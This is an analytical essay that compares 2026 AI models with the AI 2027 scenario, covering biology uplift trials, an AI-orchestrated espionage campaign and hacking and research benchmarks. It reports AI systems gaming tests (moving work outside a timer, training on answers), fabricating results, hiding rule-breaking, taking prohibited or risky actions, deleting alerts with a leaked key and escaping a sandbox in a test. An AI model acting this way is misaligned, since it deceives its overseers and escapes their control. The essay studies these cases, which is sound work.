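Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, though they put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less confidence. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task in the sequence would also be wrong, since the same model estimated a factor of only 1.32 for the core sequence.

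The partial results suggest that the models helped with some parts of the work. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group succeeded. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. The models were much less useful for assembling DNA, where they frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

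A real attacker would face some harder conditions than the trial's participants and some easier ones. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to acquire materials secretly, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker might work for much longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although much laboratory work depends on what things look like. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, and the results cannot be carried over to the much stronger models of 2026.

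The trial is strong evidence against the popular inference that a model which beats virologists on a written test can turn a beginner into a virologist. It is weaker evidence against AI 2027, which claims only that Agent-1 could help terrorists *design* bioweapons. Anthropic's planning trial is closer to that claim, and in that trial the same model, Opus 4, more than doubled people's scores.

### CB-1 and CB-2 in 2026

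Anthropic's later assessments use two chemical and biological thresholds. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the system card for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describes the higher one, CB-2, as the ability to help even well-resourced expert teams create new weapons that could do more damage than any past event. Drawing together published knowledge may be enough to meet the lower one, CB-1. AI 2027's description of Agent-1 is much closer to CB-1, because it attributes the danger to knowledge and web access and mentions no new kinds of weapon.

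Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2. The model tended to overcomplicate its plans, was poor at telling feasible ideas from infeasible ones, and struggled with problems that needed a new approach. These are failures of what AI 2027 calls research taste, a weak point even for Agent-2.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but again judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had said only that they could not exclude a danger. The new finding does not contradict the laboratory trial, because a well-resourced group already has much of the equipment and skill that the beginners in the trial lacked.

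### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic, which published the report and calls the group GTG-1002, detected the campaign in mid-September and confirmed that the attackers had broken into a handful of these organisations. It then banned the attackers' accounts and notified the organisations affected.

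Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important decisions, such as when to break in and which data to take. In a similar case Anthropic had found in June, people still directed the operations closely.

The human share of the work depends heavily on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, the human share in these examples is about 3–5%, well below the 10–20% that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. Anthropic cites the volume and pattern of requests but does not explain how it turned them into a percentage. It is also unclear whether the human share includes building the software that coordinated the attack.

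Outside experts doubted the claim. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that the security specialist Dan Tentler told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Anthropic's report also names no victims and gives no technical traces that other security companies could look for in their own records. Speed alone cannot show how much the model's own judgement contributed, because ordinary automated hacking software is just as fast and the attackers relied mostly on standard tools. Anthropic nevertheless cites peaks of several operations per second as proof that the model was working autonomously.

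MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, more cautiously attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" group. It repeats the main points of Anthropic's account, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

Anthropic's report is more believable because the company admits that Claude frequently exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. The attackers had to check everything Claude told them, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Claude's unreliability closely matches AI 2027's description of Agent-1 as a scatterbrained employee.

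OpenAI's tests from July 2025 suggest that models had limited hacking ability on their own. ChatGPT agent and its predecessors could not complete a simulated attack on a small online shop's network, even with hints. They succeeded only when the testers supplied part of the solution as code. The GTG-1002 attackers may have got further because they had skilled people and purpose-built software around the model. Nobody knows what the group would have achieved without Claude, so the campaign can't be used to measure uplift.

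Anthropic has since reported many more cases of misuse. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of malicious software, links to an Anthropic report from September 2026 and lists 37 group labels for that report. The labels alone do not show how much harm each group did or how much it relied on AI.

### Whether the forecast was right

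The AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's prediction about biology as "on track", citing OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's ASL-3. It judged models very strong at helping people hack but was unsure how well they could hack on their own.

The evidence for the biology grade is weaker than it seems, and "plausible, but not established" would have been fairer. Both decisions cited as evidence were precautions, as both companies said. They show that a leading developer would worry about this danger by late 2025, but the prediction was that the model *could* substantially help. Anthropic's planning trial partly supports that prediction, and the laboratory trial supports only a smaller effect.

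The hacking grade is about right for 2025. GTG-1002 is good evidence that a model could do a lot of hacking under human direction, which is enough to count as a "good hacker" in the scenario's loose sense. The table shows what the 2025 evidence supports.

| | Threshold treated as reached | Measured uplift | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | ASL-3 in May 2025, High in July 2025 | planning scores about 2.5 times as high; success on laboratory tasks perhaps 1.4 times as likely | none in these reports |
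| Hacking | none until OpenAI's High level in February 2026 | none from GTG-1002, which has no comparison group | a handful of confirmed break-ins |

These warnings don't help much in deciding which real model is Agent-1. AI 2027 introduces the biology and hacking dangers with Agent-1 in late 2025, but the real biology warnings came that spring and summer, with the generation of models that best fits Agent-0. The scenario also doesn't rule out that Agent-0 has weaker forms of the same abilities. A High or ASL-3 label is therefore not enough to count a real model as Agent-1.

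### Hacking and biology in the wrong order

Scott Alexander, who rewrote AI 2027's drafts, expected AI hacking to frighten people before AI bioterrorism did. He argued in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI was improving especially quickly at coding, that hacking requires no laboratory supplies, and that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. The rest of the team did not necessarily share his opinion.

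He was right about actual attacks, and all three of his reasons help to explain why the first large case was cyber espionage. But he was wrong about which danger would alarm the companies first. Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced special safeguards for biology months before GTG-1002 became public, and OpenAI did not rate a model "Critical" in hacking until GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This is most likely because companies respond to the worst possible outcome as well as to its probability. A single successful biological attack could kill far more people than a typical hack, so a developer has reason to act on much weaker evidence of biological risk.

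Alexander thought it would be good for biosafety if AI hacking became a threat first. Hacking would force governments to confront AI's security problems, so some rules might already be in place by the time models could help produce bioweapons. In 2025, protections against biological misuse came instead from individual companies and covered only their own models. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risks.

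## Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in Agent-1's release window

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's training run for Agent-1 ends that month, and the public gets the model at about the same time. Based on release dates alone, these two models are the best candidates for Agent-1.

Opus 4.6 resembles Agent-1 more closely than GPT-5.3-Codex does. Like Agent-1, it is strong at coding and hacking but has poor judgement on long projects. It beat the scenario's target for hacking contests but missed the one for computer use. GPT-5.3-Codex fits one part of the scenario better, since OpenAI credits it with helping to build itself, though OpenAI's tests found no improvement in its research skills. The AI Futures Project's estimates of the real pace of progress suggest that a full equivalent of Agent-1 would arrive later,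 between April and early September 2026.

### What Anthropic found in Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6 is a general-purpose model that launched at the same price as Opus 4.5. According to Dubach (2026), it was the first model of its class that could accept a million tokens at once. Anthropic also introduced teams of agents that divide up a programming job, and "compaction", in which the model summarises its earlier work so it can continue past its context limit. Both features help with long tasks, which Agent-1 handles poorly.

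Opus 4.6 improved unevenly on Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a score of 80.8% on the software repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 0.1 points below Opus 4.5. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, the score rose from 37.6% to 68.8%.

Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached Anthropic's "AI R&D-4" threshold, the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Agent-1 speeds up research while people manage it closely, so a model could match Agent-1 and still be well below AI R&D-4.

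Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether three months of work on better tools and software around the model could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given positive answers, several of whom had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey. All five either had an easier standard in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, so Anthropic reported 0 out of 16. It describes no similar follow-up with the other eleven, so corrections could only lower the number of positive answers.

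The staff's comments are more useful for the comparison than the count. They said that, with some help, Opus 4.6 sometimes finished a week of entry-level work in less than a day, but that it lacked "taste", struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. AI 2027 describes Agent-1 in almost exactly this way, as an employee who works very fast but needs somebody to watch the plan. Staff also reported a median productivity gain of 100%, but this measures their own work, not the company's algorithmic progress.

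Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said the case for this conclusion was more tenuous than for any previous model. Most of the company's automated tests had become too easy to be informative. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model but thought Anthropic's process for such decisions was breaking down.

Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results, because the team was short of time. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to distort its own evaluation, but found no sign that Opus 4.6 had done so. In two parts of a programming test, the model consistently used solutions that the instructions prohibited, and in ordinary use it sometimes took risky actions without asking permission.

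### GPT-5.3-Codex's part in its own development

GPT-5.3-Codex is specialised for programming and other work on a computer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) calls it the company's first model to be "instrumental in creating itself". In AI 2027, OpenBrain builds Agent-1 to help with AI research.

OpenAI says researchers used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to monitor and debug its training run, follow patterns during training, and build tools for comparing its behaviour with that of older models. Engineers used it to find bugs in the software that connects the model to users, and to adjust the number of chips serving it as demand changed. When one researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model did per turn, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote simple text classifiers, ran them over all the session logs and produced a report.

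People chose the questions in these examples, and the model did the engineering and analysis. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called the headline "Codex built itself" an overstatement, because some ordinary software companies were already using AI for similar tasks. OpenAI describes a "powerful acceleration" of its teams but gives no number, so nobody can compare it with Agent-1's multiplier of 1.5.

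OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rates the model below "High" on AI self-improvement. OpenAI equates "High" with a good mid-career research engineer. One of the tests consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model gets the code and experiment records and has to find the cause. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. It did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex on a second test, in which models have to reproduce real changes to a large internal codebase.

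The launch post and the tests are compatible, because a model that is no better at diagnosing hard problems can still save a lot of time on routine ones, especially if it is faster and staff have learned how to use it. But in that case much of the acceleration came from wider use of AI at OpenAI, and GPT-5.3-Codex was not a large step towards automated research.

### The "High" rating for hacking

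GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI reserves this level for models that remove an obstacle to large-scale hacking. A model can qualify by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of important software flaws.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the model "hits" High, according to Fortune (2026). The system card states only that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. OpenAI had used the same precautionary reasoning for biology in 2025.

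OpenAI based the decision on three tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the threshold on all of them:

- On professional-level hacking contest problems, it did as well as GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On CVE-Bench, which asks models to find and exploit real flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On OpenAI's simulated networks, where the model has to plan and complete a whole attack, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios. GPT-5.2-Codex had succeeded in eight.

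OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is the test of consistency. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so GPT-5.3-Codex's gain of three percentage points amounts to about three more successes in 102 attempts. Its High rating therefore does not by itself indicate a large jump in ability.

The simulated attacks are better evidence of one. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out how it functioned and break in. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another scenario, the model set off alarms, found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, and used it to delete the alerts.

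However, no defenders were trying to stop GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 tries. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on a separate set of multi-stage attacks, and the model completed none of them.

Agent-1's hacking ability is a side effect of its other training, but OpenAI also trained GPT-5.3-Codex directly to find software vulnerabilities, which it had not done with any earlier model. OpenAI redirected some suspicious requests to the weaker GPT-5.2 and later extended the safeguards for High capability to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

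Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking, so it gave Opus 4.6 no comparable rating, but it reported that all of its hacking tests had become too easy for the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with Opus 4.6 for a week and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. This is stronger evidence of useful hacking ability than any contest score, though experts guided at least some of the work.

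### The three benchmark targets

In footnote 29, the AI Futures Project predicts three benchmark scores for Agent-1. The table compares them with the nearest results that Anthropic and OpenAI published at launch.

| Benchmark | Agent-1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (computer use) | 80% | 72.7%, revised version | 64.7%, revised version |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 85% | 93% on 37 of the 40 tasks | other hacking tests used |
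| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.3 | other research tests used | other research tests used |

OSWorld tests whether a model can do computer tasks, such as editing documents, managing files and browsing the web, by viewing the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Both companies used a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, while the forecast is for the original, so a gap of a few points could come from the change of version. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7%, up from 38.2% for GPT-5.2-Codex but still about 15 points below the forecast.

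Opus 4.6 matched the skilled non-expert described in the forecast's footnote, but it fell short of the 80% score the footnote gives that person. Another footnote in AI 2027 gives such a person 70%, and OpenAI puts the human score on the revised benchmark at about 72%. *Claude Opus 4.6*, part of an outside summary of a later system card, gives 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major model, which is just short of the forecast.

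Cybench contains 40 problems from four "capture the flag" competitions. For each problem, the model has to break into a system or crack encryption to find a hidden string of text. In AI 2027, a score of 85% represents the performance of a top professional team on problems that take such teams four hours.

Opus 4.6 solved 93% at the first attempt, on average, but Anthropic left out three of the 40 problems for technical reasons and lack of time. Even if the model had failed all three, it would have passed the target:

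0.93 × 37 ÷ 40 ≈ 86%

The exact score depends on the setup. *Section 3*, from the same outside summary, reports a perfect score for Opus 4.6 on a set of 35 problems. It reports 89% for Opus 4.5, which scored 79% in Anthropic's February test. That ten-point difference is larger than Opus 4.6's margin over the target, but every published score for Opus 4.6 is above the target.

OpenAI reported in its launch post that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.6% on the company's own selection of hacking problems. This score can't be compared with 85% on Cybench, because the problems are different and OpenAI removed easy ones.

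On RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, the target score of 1.3 matches what top experts achieve with eight hours per task. The best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13.

Anthropic uses six similar tasks in place of RE-Bench and estimated how long an expert would need to reach various results on them. Claude Opus 4.6 did well on the tasks that take an expert up to about eight hours. It made a small language model's training run 34 times faster, compared with four times faster for the expert solution, which represents four to eight hours of work. On another task, using Anthropic's standard software, it made a low-level program 190 times faster, just short of the 200 times that Anthropic estimated would take an expert eight hours.

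Results on longer tasks were mixed. With experimental software around it, Opus 4.6 sped up the same low-level program by a factor of 427, exceeding the 300-fold speedup considered equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. On another 40-hour task, writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, it passed 66% of the harder checks, short of the required 90%.

These results make it plausible that Opus 4.6 was near the RE-Bench target, but they cannot confirm it. Anthropic usually reported the best of 30 attempts, which favours a model that is usually mediocre but occasionally does very well. A single score is also a poor guide to what a model could do for a company that builds good tools for it, since different software produced a more than twofold gain.

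### METR's estimate and Kokotajlo's forecast

METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, more than double the 5 hours 20 minutes it had published for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released ten weeks before Opus 4.6. METR's estimates are less certain for tasks this long, but the difference is large enough that Opus 4.6 was very probably better at such tasks than Opus 4.5.

Two months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved up their forecasts for the arrival of an "automated coder". They use the term for AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

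Part of the change came from METR's new task suite, which showed a faster trend, and from Opus 4.6 and other new models, which continued it. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also changed what he thought a given time horizon was worth. He had assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years. He reduced this to one year "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling the lower requirement brings the date forward by roughly six months:

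log₂(3) × 4 months ≈ 6.3 months

This assumes a constant doubling time, unlike the team's full model. It still suggests that Kokotajlo's impression of one model accounted for a substantial part of a shift of more than a year. An experienced forecaster's impression is some evidence, particularly when benchmarks have become too easy, but it is not an independent check on METR's number. The team also cited sales as a sign that coding agents had become much more useful. Claude Code was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

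### When an equivalent of Agent-1 was due

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress had been 65% as fast as in AI 2027. It raised this estimate to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70–90% in August.

The February figure covers only the numerical predictions for 2025, and it averages very different results. The AI Futures Project graded time horizons, benchmark scores and business results. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, but the company didn't reach a $500 billion valuation until October, while OpenBrain reaches it in June in the scenario.

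Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so the team first averaged within each category to keep compute from dominating the overall average. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The later estimates could also draw on the first half of 2026. They are better read as revised judgements of the overall pace than as measurements of particular months.

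To turn a pace into a date, divide the time that something takes in the scenario by the pace. The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 at the start of April 2025, and Agent-1's training run ends 11 months later, at the end of February 2026. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same progress takes about 17 months:

11 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 16.9

| Pace relative to AI 2027 | Months from publication | Agent-1 equivalent due |
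|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | April 2026 |
| 75% | 15 | late June 2026 |
| 70% | 16 | late July 2026 |
| 65% | 17 | early September 2026 |

By this calculation, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out two to seven months too early to correspond to the finished Agent-1. They could still correspond to the version that OpenBrain uses internally at the end of 2025, nine months after AI 2027 was published. At 90% of the scenario's pace, those nine months become ten, ending in early February 2026, when both models came out. At 65%, even the internal version would not be due until late May.

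The AI Futures Project used the same method to estimate when AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence, which takes all of 2027 in the scenario. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expects training compute and research staff to grow more slowly in future. That adjustment matters much less for Agent-1, which is only months away from the period the estimates cover.

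The three benchmark targets did not slip by the same proportion, although all of these dates assume that everything in AI 2027 does. Anthropic passed the hacking target in February, on the scenario's schedule, but its Mythos Preview still fell slightly short of the computer-use target. AI's effect on AI research, which matters most for identifying Agent-1, was behind schedule in the February assessment, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Real companies had therefore started further back than the scenario assumed.

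## Claude Mythos Preview as Agent-1 or Agent-2

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it would not sell the model to the public. The main reason it gave was the model's skill at hacking. In AI 2027, the first model OpenBrain withholds from the public is Agent-2, in January 2027, so some readers call Mythos Preview an Agent-2 that came about a year early.

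Mythos Preview is comparable to Agent-2 at hacking and at very little else. As a researcher, it looks much more like a good version of Agent-1. It is extremely fast on well-defined problems but unreliable on vague ones, and somebody has to check what it writes.

### From a restricted preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely on 24 February. The company first spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage its internal systems, a precaution it had not taken with any earlier model.

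Outsiders got access six weeks later through Project Glasswing, in which organisations that maintain important software use the model to find and fix flaws. At the launch, Anthropic (2026) named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations took part at first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations.

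Anthropic withheld the model voluntarily, since its safety policy did not require it to. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 whose maker initially kept it from the public altogether. OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2 in 2019 because it didn't know what the model might do, whereas Anthropic worried specifically that anyone with a credit card could use Mythos to attack every major operating system and browser. The programmer Simon Willison, who has no stake in Anthropic's marketing, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

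In June Anthropic released a successor, which it describes as one new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 went at first only to Glasswing partners. *Behold Mythos!* lists Fable 5's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. So from June anyone could buy most of the capabilities that Anthropic had withheld in April, though not the ability to hack.

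### How far ahead of the trend it was

METR estimated the 50% time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because it has few tasks long enough that the model fails them about half the time. Once a model succeeds at most of the tasks, the estimate depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. The bottom of the interval is below the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, so this measurement alone doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was better.

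Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies' claims, thought the model was close to trend. METR's main figure supports him. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two months before it announced Mythos Preview. If horizons double every four months, the expected value in April was

12 hours × 2^(2/4) ≈ 17 hours

and METR's figure was at least 16. The 80% horizon is less favourable to his view. It rose from about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 to 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which is 1.4 doublings in a period when the trend predicts half of one. On that measure the model was between three and four months ahead of trend. The 80% horizon also deserves somewhat more trust here, because METR has plenty of three-hour tasks compared with 16-hour ones.

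Anthropic has its own evidence of a jump. It adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index by adding hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, and compared how fast its best models had improved in two periods:

slope ratio = recent points per year ÷ earlier points per year

The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which model Anthropic chose as the start of the recent period. That is too wide a range to support a firm conclusion. The calculation uses only the few Anthropic models that set a new high, and hardly any of the benchmarks are difficult enough to measure Mythos Preview's score precisely. Anthropic warns that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could raise or lower the result, and says it does not know whether the faster pace will continue.

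Marcus was probably a little too dismissive, but he was closer to the truth than anyone who saw a year's progress arrive at once. At the recent rate, a year's progress is three doublings, so a jump that large would have put the model at eight times the trend, and METR measured nothing close to that.

### The hacking results

In AI 2027, Agent-2 is "only" a little worse than the best human hackers, but officials are alarmed because thousands of copies can work at once. Mythos Preview fits this description better than that of Agent-1, which is merely a good hacker.

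The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and in six of ten in a later round. The improvement may be partly luck, because with so few attempts, a difference at least this large would occur more than a third of the time even if the true success rate had stayed the same.

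Finishing at all is the more important result, because a long chain punishes small errors. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard, that they are independent, and that one failure ends the attempt. A model that finishes three times in ten then has to get each step right about 96% of the time:

0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963

If a model gets only one try at each step, it needs a 98% success rate per step to finish six attacks in ten. Real attacks allow some retries, so the true requirement is lower, but the need for high reliability at every step explains why earlier models could do most of the steps and still not finish an attack.

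Anthropic's own tests show a similar change. In work with Mozilla, Opus 4.6 had turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made this into a formal test with 250 trials, and Mythos Preview succeeded reliably. Almost all of its successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, the model still did better than its predecessors. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test left out some of the defences that protect a real browser.

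An outside tester whom Anthropic does not name found that Mythos Preview could carry out a corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. No other leading model had done this. The tester concluded that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security and no active defenders. The model failed on a simulated industrial control system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated computer meant to contain whatever runs on it).

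None of these tests included an active defender, so they don't show precisely how the model compares with the best human hackers. The flaws that Glasswing partners have found in real software are better evidence, since nobody designed them for a test. It is reasonable to class the model as Agent-2 in hacking.

### Agent-2's skills as a researcher

The other reason for the reading, that both companies withheld their models, is weaker than it sounds. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 back because of its dangers and to concentrate on internal research, and the AI Futures Project puts "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing the decision. Only a small circle of staff, a few dozen officials and Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. Anthropic, by contrast, publicly described Mythos Preview in a report of more than 240 pages and gave dozens of companies access to it, including some competitors.

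The date doesn't quite match Agent-2 either. Agent-2 appears in January 2027, nine months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Such an early arrival would need explaining, because progress on most other measures was slower than in the scenario.

Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, which doubles the overall pace if algorithms account for half of all progress. Anthropic's best estimate for Mythos Preview is an overall multiplier below 2, which is lower than Agent-2's but consistent with Agent-1's 1.25.

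In AI 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering. Taken alone, Mythos Preview's results on Anthropic's timed tasks might suggest that it has already reached that level. The table gives the best results and Anthropic's estimate of how long an expert would need to reach each reference value.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
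| Speeding up a low-level program | 190 times | 399 times | 300 times in 40 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34 times | 52 times | 4 times in 4–8 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 in 40 hours |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 in 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler (harder checks passed) | 66% | 77% | 90% in 40 hours |

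All five tasks are scored automatically. These models do best on tasks like that, but they can also cheat to raise their scores. In one trial, Mythos Preview got a faster time on the training task by moving work to where the timer didn't count it. In another, it trained its forecasting model on the answers. Anthropic excluded these attempts and noted that it had not seen either trick in these tests before.

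Mythos Preview looks much less capable in day-to-day work at Anthropic. The company believes it is not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, particularly senior ones, and lists mistakes that would be surprising from a competent colleague. While writing a tutorial, the model reported that a training run had finished because it mistook the target for the progress so far. Asked whether a piece of Anthropic's own software accepted a particular input type, it gave two confident, contradictory answers, though a single test would have settled the question. In another case, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on unchanged code, to get a lucky measurement it could record as a new best.

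Anthropic also asked 18 staff members whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. One thought it already could, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. In the survey on Opus 4.6, five of 16 people had also given a positive answer, though the count fell after Anthropic questioned them further. Anthropic suspected that follow-up questions would lower the count this time too, but didn't ask any. The two surveys were tiny and not identical, but they give no sign that the new model was much closer than Opus 4.6 to doing the whole job.

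### Judgement, and survival outside the company

Nobody can say whether Mythos Preview's research taste is at the 25th percentile of Anthropic's scientists, as Agent-2's is among OpenBrain's. Eli Lifland told AXRP that how quickly AI improves at research taste "essentially hasn't been studied at all", at least in public, although it may be the most important input to the team's forecast of a fast takeoff. He suggested testing whether models can predict the results of experiments.

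In the closest thing to such a test, one of Anthropic's outside partners gave the model an unpublished machine learning problem whose solution depends on five insights. Mythos Preview found four of them and Opus 4.6 found two. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to think of those four, build them and test them. This was a real advance, and Mythos Preview might have done better if it had not been short of time.

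But the partner also found that Mythos Preview judged the quality of its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Those weaknesses helped keep it from reaching the fifth insight. The problem also had a clear goal and quick feedback, which most research lacks. In the first weeks of internal use at Anthropic, staff several times credited the model with a major research contribution of its own that proved real but smaller on closer inspection. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified, which takes skilled engineering but not the judgment to decide what to study.

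Agent-2's most frightening trait is that it might survive outside the company. An incident during Anthropic's testing sounds very similar. Testers put an earlier version of Mythos Preview in a sandbox and told it to escape and message the researcher in charge. It escaped, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

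However, the testers had told the model to escape, and the sandbox was separate from the machines that held its weights. The model got a message out without copying itself. To match Agent-2, it would also need to steal its own weights, which are a very large file, find enough powerful chips to run them, and stay hidden for weeks. The outside tester found that the model could not break out of a well-maintained sandbox, which casts doubt on even the first step. Mythos Preview had some of the skills needed to survive on its own, but no public test has combined them.

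Agent-2 is also designed never to finish training, with OpenBrain updating its weights every day on data generated by the previous version. Anthropic tested and distributed a final version of Mythos Preview, as is usual for AI models.

### The case for Agent-1

Mythos Preview fits the description of Agent-1 well. Anthropic's staff said its main weaknesses included taste, checking its own work, and managing a vague, week-long task. Agent-1 needs close management for the same reasons. Like Agent-1, early versions of Mythos Preview also occasionally appeared to hide what they had done after breaking a rule, in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions.

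The dates fit too. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview in February 2026, the month when OpenBrain's training run for Agent-1 ends. For the public release, the closest real event is Fable 5, which came out on 9 June, a little over 14 months after the AI Futures Project published its scenario. Agent-1's training run ends after 11 months, so Fable 5 corresponds to progress at about 77% of the scenario's pace:

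11 ÷ 14.3 ≈ 0.77

This is within the 70–90% that the AI Futures Project estimated in August. Fable 5's safeguards also serve the same purpose as Agent-1's refusals.

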